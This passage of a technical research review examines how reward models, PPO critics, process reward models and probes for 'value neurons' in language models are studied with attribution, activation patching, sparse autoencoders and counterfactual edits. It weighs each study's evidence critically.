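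The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final list. Patching the first layer also changes the input to every later layer, so it measures the total effect. An effect of 30.31 is also nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the scores of the two responses in a helpfulness pair, which suggests that patching put the network in a state that no real response would produce.

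Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late MLPs to redundancy, since other parts of the network can compensate when one changes. This can't be the whole explanation for the final MLP, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it. Perhaps the final MLP adds about the same amount to both responses, so exchanging its activations would change little even if its contribution is large.

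The test used only one preference pair for each entry in the table, so the exact correlations mean little, but it shows that a large contribution doesn't prove a large causal effect. Removing the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun confirmed what attribution had suggested, whereas intervening in these reward models contradicted the attribution. This strengthens the case for checking attributions by intervening.

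The effects of an intervention can be hard to interpret, however. *reward-lens* includes a test that adds a direction representing a concept, such as agreement or confidence, to the network's activations. In the Skywork model, adding "confidence" raised the score, but so did adding "hedging", its near opposite. The two directions may share something other than the concepts they are named for. For all six concepts, the effect was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w. Simple algebra would give this result if the directions were added just before the reward head, so the test may reveal little beyond the alignments themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant in normal use, so it may succeed without revealing how the unmodified network works.

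### Safety features and altered training data

Single components rarely correspond to a readable concept, so researchers also look for features that combine many activations. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for safety-related features in two small reward models, with about one and three billion parameters. They had trained both on roughly 102,000 preference pairs about safety.

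Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few features. It converts each list of activations into 16,384 feature strengths, then sets all but the 64 largest to zero before rebuilding the list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each is more likely to stand for something recognisable. The matrix factorization in the CoinRun study had a similar purpose but produced only a handful of features.

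To find features that distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, Shi and colleagues gave each feature the score

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02, while one with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. GPT-4o, a language model, then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

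The feature labels may be inaccurate. GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings to more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features, but this shows only that they agree about how relevant the features are to safety. The top feature is labeled as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, yet it was more active in the chosen responses, which should be the safer ones. It may respond to harmful topics in general, even when a response refuses to discuss them.

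Shi and colleagues tested the features by changing the training data. They used the 32 features to score every preference pair by how strongly it favoured safe behaviour, reversed the judges' choice in the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. For comparison, they reversed random pairs and pairs selected by the gap between their two reward scores. The table shows how accurately the larger model then ranked responses on RewardBench.

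| Pairs reversed (5% of the data) | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86% | 89.11% |
| Random pairs | 93.92% | 84.64% |
| Selected by reward gap | 81.08% | 54.47% |
| Selected by safety features | 75.14% | 90.50% |

Selecting pairs by their safety features lowered safety performance the most and did not lower general chat performance. The chat result is a control, like the failures at enemies when researchers removed CoinRun's buzzsaw feature. This result is good evidence that the features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety.

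Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised accuracy on safety from 94.86% to 96.46% in the larger model and from 92.30% to 94.20% in the smaller one. These gains are less convincing because, in the smaller model, removing random pairs also produced results between 91.22% and 92.97%, depending on how many were removed.

These experiments change the training data, not the features, so they don't show that the original reward model uses the 32 features to calculate its score. A feature could help identify safety-related pairs without affecting the score. Deleting the features from the trained network and scoring the same responses again would test this. A simpler method, such as asking GPT-4o to rate the pairs directly, might have found the same pairs, but the comparisons don't include one.

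Another approach is to build the features into the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), a linear reward head takes the features of a sparse autoencoder as input, so the score is a weighted sum of those features. We therefore know that the features affect the score, though their labels can still be wrong.

Sparse autoencoders don't always find readable features either. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) rebuilt autoencoders that an earlier study had used on preference data and found that study's features difficult to replicate. Using activations from leading reward models didn't make the features easier to interpret. But these autoencoders had only 32 features, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger ones in *SAFER*.

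### Changing one property of a response

Counterfactual tests carry over to reward models most directly, because researchers can edit a response and score it again. However, it is hard to change only one property of a response. Naderi and colleagues could remove a diamond from Crafter by changing a few numbers, but doubling an answer's length also changes its content.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied how to measure the effect of a single attribute, such as length, on a response's score. The simplest way is to compare the average scores of long and short responses. But long responses may also be more detailed or better formatted, so the comparison mixes these effects. Asking a language model to rewrite each response with only the length changed is better, but the rewriter also makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

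Their solution is to rewrite each response twice, once to change the property and once to change it back, and then compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. To test this, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model scored one such review −7.6. After the rewriter made it begin with a consonant, the score was −5.6, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. But the rewriter had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of 0.

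Across several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the simple comparison. This conclusion assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption probably holds less well for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

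*DynaCF* (2026) shortens the chosen response only if it is much longer than the rejected one, and accepts only edits that keep most of the original words. In mathematics and code, an edit must keep a larger share of the words and every number. If no edit passes these checks, *DynaCF* doesn't treat the pair as evidence of a bias.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on tasks with known answers. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong solution with a correct one, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477. An older model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length,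 and may have overcorrected.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also describes reward models that give lower scores to longer mathematical solutions. This evidence is weaker because the comparison is between different solutions rather than versions of the same one. Harder problems may lead to solutions that are both longer and worse.

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained this kind of hedge. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question whose answers the reward model would otherwise have ranked correctly. The five models then ranked the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

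To remove these biases, Fein and colleagues used almost the same operation that made a CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws. They took the difference between the average final activations for responses with and without the relevant property, and removed that direction from those activations. With a linear reward head, this has the same effect as removing the direction from the head's weights. The edit therefore tests how the reward head uses the final activations, but not how the earlier layers produced them.

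The method reduced the biases for length and hedging, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. It couldn't remove the tendency to agree with a mistaken user without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that this bias overlaps with useful information in the network. The buzzsaw experiment didn't reveal this limit, because ignoring a buzzsaw is never useful in CoinRun.

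Christian and colleagues made the most exact edits, since they used single-token responses and tried every token. But replacing one word with another changes meaning, spelling and frequency together, so even these edits don't isolate one property. They therefore corrected statistically for how positive or negative each word was. More common words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, and in eight when it asked for the "worst". They suspect that this preference comes from the language models that developers used to build the reward models.

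Some models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think these words may have appeared disproportionately often in rejected or unsafe responses. If so, the models again learned to penalize a correlate of bad responses instead of what made them bad. They didn't retrain a model on different data to confirm this. Reward models also usually train on full responses rather than single words, so the scores may not predict how the models treat the same words in a paragraph.

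*RewardExplainer* (2026) combines explanation with both kinds of intervention. The researchers generate possible reasons for a reward model's preferences and keep only those that pass counterfactual tests. They found six candidate biases in one model using 50 pairs of responses. They then created training data in which the suspected cues no longer went with better responses, much as moving the coin in some CoinRun levels separated it from the wall. Further training on such data made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues on two benchmarks.

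*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead changes the reward model's internal activations during scoring. It addresses biases including preferences for length, exclamation marks and bold text, which researchers can measure by counting characters. Such cues are easier to test than agreement with the user, because an edit can remove an exclamation mark without changing anything else.

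### Diversity, behaviour and anticipation

These experiments directly test whether the tools work on reward models, whether reward models rely on correlates, and whether attribution needs an intervention to confirm it. The case for applying the diversity hypothesis to reward models still rests on analogy. In CoinRun, features became readable as the number of training levels grew. If the analogy holds, a reward model will develop readable features for a quality such as politeness only if that quality varies enough in its preference data.

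The prediction may not hold in this form. The CoinRun networks started from random weights, so all their features came from playing the game. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of text. It may have a readable feature for politeness before it is trained on any preference pairs, and training on a narrow set of pairs might only change how much weight that feature gets.

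A proper test would involve training reward models from the same language model on equally large sets of pairs, with some sets drawn from very few kinds of prompt and others from very many. Raters who don't know which set was used to train each model would then judge the models' features. Keeping the number of pairs equal would separate the effect of diversity from that of the amount of data. The raters would also have to judge the original language model's features, to find out which ones were there before the reward training.

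Researchers have only partly tested how reward models affect behaviour. Best-of-n selection gives the clearest evidence, because the score directly determines which response the user sees. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction and had each reward model choose among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The link is less direct with PPO, and Reber and colleagues leave open how a property's effect on the score influences the behaviour of a language model trained on that score. The grid world with two goals is a reason for caution, because a badly wrong reward function produced nearly the right behaviour there.

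Claims about anticipation don't carry over to a reward model that scores finished responses. Its score doesn't estimate future reward, because nothing comes after the response. Nadaf plots how the gap between two responses grows through the layers of the Skywork model, and on average it reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through. The curve follows the stages of a single calculation, not the passage of time, though it may look like a value estimate rising over an episode.

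For the same reason, reward models for language models have no equivalent to splitting a forecast by time step, but they do have one to splitting it by kind of reward. ArmoRM's 19 scores resemble the separate values for gold and treasure in CliffWorld, except that each score describes a quality of the response rather than a future reward.

When a reward model scores an unfinished response, it rates the text so far rather than predicting the score of the finished response. Suppose a policy is equally likely to complete a response in a way that scores 4 or in a way that scores 0. The unfinished response has a value of 2 under that policy, before discounting. A reward model might score the same text −3 because a judge would dislike an answer that stops mid-sentence, and both numbers could be correct.

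## Value estimates inside language models

The counterparts of the critics in game-playing agents are networks that predict how a half-written answer will turn out, not reward models that score a text as it stands. These networks include the critics that PPO trains alongside a language model, some process reward models, and small probes that researchers train on a language model's activations.

### The value of a half-written answer

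Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe text generation in the same terms as a game. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which the environment simply adds to the text. Every token brings a reward of 0 except the last, when a reward model or an automatic checker scores the finished response. There is no discounting. (Training also penalises the language model for drifting too far from the model it started as.)

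The value of a half-written answer is the average final score over the ways the current model might finish it. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the model will get it right. For example, if the model has set up an equation and 60 of every 100 continuations from there reach the right answer, the value is 0.6. If the next sentence contains a sign error from which only 5 in 100 continuations recover, the value falls to 0.05 and the TD error is −0.55, although no reward has arrived. If a reward model supplies the score instead, its arbitrary zero point shifts every value by the same amount and cancels out of the advantages.

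Such forecasts are unusually easy to check in text. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so the uncertainty comes from the model's own sampling. Researchers can also easily run rollouts from any earlier state by feeding the text back in.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used rollouts to estimate how the value changes as a model solves competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps hardly affect it. In one of their examples, the value rose at a single step, after which every continuation was correct. An accurate critic's estimates would therefore often stay nearly constant, with a few jumps.

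### A critic as large as the model

When PPO is used to train a language model, the critic is usually a separate network of the same size. Developers start from the reward model, or from a copy of the language model modified to output a single number as the reward model does. At every token, the critic is trained to predict the score the response eventually receives.

For a language model with seven billion parameters, training the critic takes 112 GB of memory, which doubles PPO's memory use. Many recent methods do without a critic. GRPO and RLOO, for example, sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline. In the simplest version, if five of eight responses are correct, the baseline is 0.625. Every token of a correct response then gets an advantage of 0.375, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.625.

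This average estimates the value of the prompt before the model has written anything, so the decisive step in a solution gets no more credit than the filler around it. Methods of this kind still often match PPO, which led Kazemnejad and colleagues to suspect that PPO's critics weren't distinguishing good steps from bad ones either.

### Critics against sampled continuations

To test a critic's value estimates, researchers took states from the training of a seven-billion-parameter model, ran 256 continuations from each, and averaged the results to approximate the state's true value. For a state with a true value of 0.5, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.03. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the average. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. Some of its errors were severe, as it gave high estimates for states from which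 the model nearly always failed and low estimates for states from which it nearly always succeeded.

The critic did worse at comparing steps. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected from picking at random.

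These critics were well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that a critic accounts for. Their explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic could reach values this high by recognising which problems the model usually solves, even if it could not tell a good next step from a bad one. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap in robotics, where critics fitted their training targets closely but estimated the true values poorly.

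The critic's errors also grew as the solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones. Training had sampled 64 responses to each problem, so the critic had many chances to memorise, as did the critics trained on only 200 levels of Ninja. Comparing the critic's errors on training problems and new ones would test this explanation.

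VinePPO, the method the paper proposes, replaces the critic with the average of nine rollouts from each step. By the same measure, its estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time, and it reliably picked the best of five steps. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. But the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, and the smaller one in about one third. Because the two methods differed only in their value estimates, this is good evidence that the critic's errors were limiting PPO's performance.

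Nine rollouts can only give estimates that are multiples of 1/9, so for a true value of 0.5 the closest possible estimates are 0.444 and 0.556, and both count as wrong. VinePPO could therefore score 70% to 90% only if most of the states had values near 0 or 1, where the outcome was almost decided. The critic's 65% was measured on the same mostly easy states, so it is weak evidence of how well the critic forecasts when the outcome is still open.

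A critic that gets the direction of a change in value wrong does more harm than one with a constant bias. *TPPO* derives this for training with a single final reward R, no discounting, and λ = 1, where the advantage at any point is R − V. Suppose the true value rises from 0.3 to 0.6 between two points in a response that turns out to be correct (R = 1). The true advantages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the earlier point should get more credit. If the critic's estimate instead falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its advantages are 0.5 and 0.6, and the later point gets more credit. The order of the advantages reverses whenever the estimated and true values move in opposite directions.

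These results could be a reason to improve critics or to drop them, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues for improving them. It proposes generative critics, which produce text to arrive at an estimate, and compares them with standard critics, which output a number directly. When both learned to predict the same fixed value function, the generative critics improved more with size and were less affected by randomness. Predicting the average reward of eight responses for every state, as critic-free methods in effect do, approximated the function poorly.

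*Bringing Value Models Back* reports that, in training on mathematics, methods with a critic needed fewer samples than those without, and generative critics did better than ordinary ones in the long run. The test on a fixed value function leaves out one of the main difficulties of real training, which is that the correct values change along with the policy.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) introduces POISE, a method that uses less compute by replacing the separate critic with a small readout fitted to the internal states of the language model being trained. POISE scored higher overall than PPO with a full-size critic on both models tested, but the gaps were small and PPO did better in some comparisons. On code, PPO led by 73.05 to 71.75 with Qwen3-4B and trailed by 62.46 to 63.96 with OLMo-3-7B. POISE may have scored higher overall because a full-size critic has to learn the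 value of every partial response from rare final rewards while the policy is changing.

These scores are only indirect evidence that the readout was accurate, because they measure how well the language models performed after training, and even an inaccurate critic can help training. Still, a small readout could hardly have replaced a whole critic unless the model's activations already contained some information about how likely the model was to succeed.

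### Correct steps and promising steps

Process reward models resemble critics in that they score each step of a response, but whether they forecast anything depends on what their training labels mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that judge whether the current step is correct from value models, which estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

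The two numbers can be far apart. A correct first step in a very hard problem may have a value of 0.1, because the model will probably go wrong later. A step with an arithmetic slip may have a value of 0.7 if the model usually notices the slip, or if the slip doesn't affect the final answer.

Paying people to label steps as correct or incorrect is expensive, so many developers generate labels from rollouts. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. Their "soft" label was the share of completions that reached the right answer, which is a rough value estimate for the model that wrote them. Their "hard" label counted a step as correct if at least one of the eight completions succeeded. If the model's true chance of success from a step is 10%, all eight completions fail about 43% of the time, so even this lenient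 rule would often mark a correct step in a hard problem as wrong.

They then trained process reward models on labels from different sources and gave each model two tests. In best-of-8 selection, the model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score is the share of picks with the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

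| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on the two tests, although their best-of-8 scores differ only slightly and none beats a simple majority vote, which scores 66.2%. Rollout labels should help more with best-of-8, which depends on predicting the final answer, than with ProcessBench, which depends on judging steps.

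The human labels came from a different dataset, so the fairest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, which both labelled the same solutions. Which model scored higher depended on difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rollout-trained model scored 74.0 and the judge-trained model 60.9. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, they scored 19.8 and 36.1, and the rollout-trained model accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge-trained model. This would be expected if the rollout-trained model had learned to forecast success, because the forecast for a hard problem is poor even when every step so far is right.

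Correct answers can also follow from incorrect steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers and found errors in a substantial share of them, especially on harder problems. On ProcessBench solutions of this type, a model trained on a public set of rollout labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, while the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. The rollout labels and the judge's labels put the error in the same place for about 40% of the samples, and training on only those samples did about as well on ProcessBench as training on all of the judge's labels.

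The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them. Multiplying them gives a sensible score for the whole solution if each is the probability that a step is correct, but it counts the same risk repeatedly if each is a forecast of success. A solution whose value stays at 0.8 for ten steps would get a product of about 0.11, even though the last forecast already reflects the earlier steps. Consistent with this, using only the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while products and minimums worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

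A low ProcessBench score shows that a rollout-trained model is poor at finding errors, which a forecast of success can't do reliably. The model may still forecast well. To test it as a value estimate, researchers would have to compare its scores with the outcomes of fresh rollouts from the same model that completed the training solutions.

### A forecast before the first word

Critics and process reward models are separate networks. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value estimate inside the language model that writes the answer. Their reason for expecting one is an equation for an idealised optimal policy that also keeps some randomness:

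log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ (tau) determines how random the policy is. The equation connects the policy to values only through the advantage, Q − V. A model could therefore choose its words perfectly without representing how likely it is to succeed, like the actor on the assembly line. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model does represent this likelihood.

The researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer on the activations of a single layer of the language model. They call each number in these activations a neuron. The probe outputs a value estimate after every token, and training minimises the squared TD errors over the response. The final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They chose TD learning because a probe that predicts the final reward directly might rely on fixed properties of the question.

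However, unless training holds the later estimate in each pair fixed, as DQN does, the probe can lower its loss by reacting late to good or bad news. Suppose one token settles the outcome, so that the true value moves from 0.5 to 1 or 0. Correct estimates give squared errors of 0.25 and then 0. Estimates that move only halfway at first, to 0.75 or 0.25, give 0.0625 twice, a total of 0.125.

The main test uses the probe's estimate at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Xu and colleagues score these estimates by AUC, the probability that a question the model later answers correctly gets a higher estimate than one it answers wrongly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not measure calibration.

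To see how many neurons the probe needed, the researchers removed its inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The AUC hardly fell even when less than 1% of the neurons were left, a few dozen in models of this size. They call these remaining neurons value neurons. The AUC was similarly stable for several models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and for questions about science, programming and following instructions as well as mathematics. At the end of a finished response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

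Related models also shared some of their value neurons. The top 1% of neurons in a Qwen base model and in a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.283 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.005 for random sets. About 44% of each set was shared. Much of the information was apparently in place before reinforcement learning began.

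A flat curve shows that a few neurons are enough for the probe, but not that the rest lack the information. If many neurons carry the same information, a probe trained on a random 1% might do nearly as well. A comparison with simpler predictors suggests that there may also be little information to locate. The table gives the average AUC over four models and two question sets, MATH500 (mathematics) and ARC (science).

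| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all neurons | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

Question length predicts almost as well as the value neurons do. With Qwen3.5-0.8B it predicts better, at 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 against 0.63 on ARC. The value neurons in this comparison come from layers 2 to 4, where the model has only begun to process the question. The probe may therefore be relying on surface features that correlate with difficulty, much as the Crafter critic used the inventory as a sign of progress. TD training doesn't prevent this, because the question's length is already available in the first state. Testing the probe on questions of equal length would show how well it predicts without that information.

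The lead over the linear probe is also hard to interpret. The two probes differ in form and training, and Xu and colleagues report the value neurons' AUC at whichever pruning level gave the best result. If they tested on a fifth of the 500 questions in MATH500, as their settings suggest, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a gap of that size for a single model is weak evidence. The average across models is more reliable, and a probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B also did best on GSM8K, with an AUC of 0.692 against 0.661 for question length. These activations probably do contain a forecast, but a weak one that adds only slightly to what question length already predicts.

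### Neurons that follow the TD error

A forecast made before the answer could be a fixed judgement about the question. It would be more like a critic's forecast if the model also registered changes while writing its answer. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already looked for TD learning inside Llama 3 70B. But they studied how the model learns to solve reinforcement learning problems from examples in its input, not how it forecasts its own success.

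Xu and colleagues split each response into paragraphs and used rollouts to estimate the value at the end of each one. The TD error of a paragraph is positive if the paragraph made success more likely. They then trained a second, smaller probe to predict this error from the average activations during the paragraph. Pruning again barely changed its performance. They call the remaining neurons dopamine neurons, after the brain cells whose activity follows errors in predicted reward, but say the analogy doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

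Neuron 1,517 in layer 5 is an example. On a problem that the model seemed unlikely to solve but did, the neuron's activation peaked when the model found the critical step and again when it derived the final result. On another problem that the model was expected to solve, the activation dipped where the reasoning went wrong. The neuron was also among the top 50 in its layer on another set of math problems. Like the Seaquest curve, these are selected examples, and the neuron might respond to the way people write when they reach a result or make a mistake.

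The statistical evidence covers only large changes, because the researchers trained and tested only on paragraphs whose TD error was above 0.3 or below −0.3. With this threshold, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over all layers, was 0.281. It was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.193 with a threshold of 0.4.

Leaving out the small changes makes the task easier because the remaining errors fall into two separate groups, large rises and large falls, and a probe can get a positive correlation just by telling them apart. If most steps hardly change the value, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, the filter also leaves out most of the text. The test therefore can't show whether the probe stays inactive on that text, as a detector of forecast errors should. Part of the weak correlation at low thresholds may come from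 noise in the rollouts, which matters more when the true changes are small.

The probe was nevertheless useful for guiding a search. At each paragraph, the language model wrote four candidates and the probe picked one. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. The gain over random choice was 2.3 points for the smaller Qwen model and about 8 for the other two. All four candidates start from the same state, so the one with the highest TD error also leads to the highest value. The probe therefore forecasts success here, and a good pick needn't be a correct step. Xu and colleagues used the probe from the best layer for this test, which may make the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new problems.

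### What happened without the value neurons

None of these results shows that the language model itself uses the forecast. With both the small readout in POISE and the search, people extract a number and feed it into another procedure. Xu and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time, and having a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model answer MATH500 again. The model's accuracy without this change was 75.2%.

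| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Top neurons of a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Neurons selected by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

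The value neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but an accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the model broke down generally rather than losing only a forecast of its success. Solving an equation doesn't obviously require such a forecast. Removing the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun had a much more specific effect. The corresponding prediction here would be a change in behaviour that plausibly depends on a forecast, such as checking a result, abandoning an approach or expressing doubt.

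Xu and colleagues looked for a specific effect by comparing reasoning with factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. They take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

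Answer length could also explain this pattern. A factual answer takes a few words, while a mathematical solution can take hundreds of sentences, which gives the intervention more chances to cause an error. If it caused an error in 1% of sentences, it would spoil 1% of one-sentence answers but about 40% of 50-sentence answers. Factual questions also have correct answers, so a neuron that predicts success in general should matter as much for them as for mathematics. Long tasks without a right answer, such as retelling a story, would be a better control.

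In the control, removing the neurons that the next-token probe relied on most did no damage, even though the model certainly uses information about the next token to produce it. The neurons most useful to a probe can therefore be ones the model doesn't need, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. So zeroing the value neurons may do harm for some reason other than the loss of the forecast that the probe reads from them.

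One possible explanation for the damage is that the value neurons have unusually large activations. Language models have a few neurons whose activations are far larger than the rest, and setting these to zero can disrupt everything that follows. Xu and colleagues zeroed several such groups separately in layer 2. Accuracy stayed at 76.0% without the neurons with "massive activations" and fell to 65.8% without the so-called rogue dimensions, compared with 37.0% without the value neurons. This counts against the explanation in layer 2 but does not rule it out for the much greater damage in layers 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and name large activations and the stability of the selected neurons as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not give its results.

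In another causal test, zeroing the value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks and dips of neuron 1,517, while zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly affected them. But this test removed 20% of the neurons, not 1%. Also, if removing value neurons disrupts the model's calculations in general, it would disrupt this neuron too.

The models' stated confidence, however, is a hint that most of them didn't use a forecast of success that a probe could read. A model with access to such a forecast should use it when asked to rate its chance of answering correctly. But on these questions, the stated ratings had an average AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons. Only Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 did equally well with both, at 0.69. Most of the models apparently left the forecast unused, though they were small and may just be bad at turning such information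 into a number.

A more direct test would shift the value neurons' activity slightly instead of deleting the neurons, using the same kind of control as the test proposed for the Pong actor. If raising the probe's estimate made the model check its work less often or state more confidence, while its text stayed coherent, that would show that the model uses the forecast. Xu and colleagues describe steering these neurons as a natural next step.
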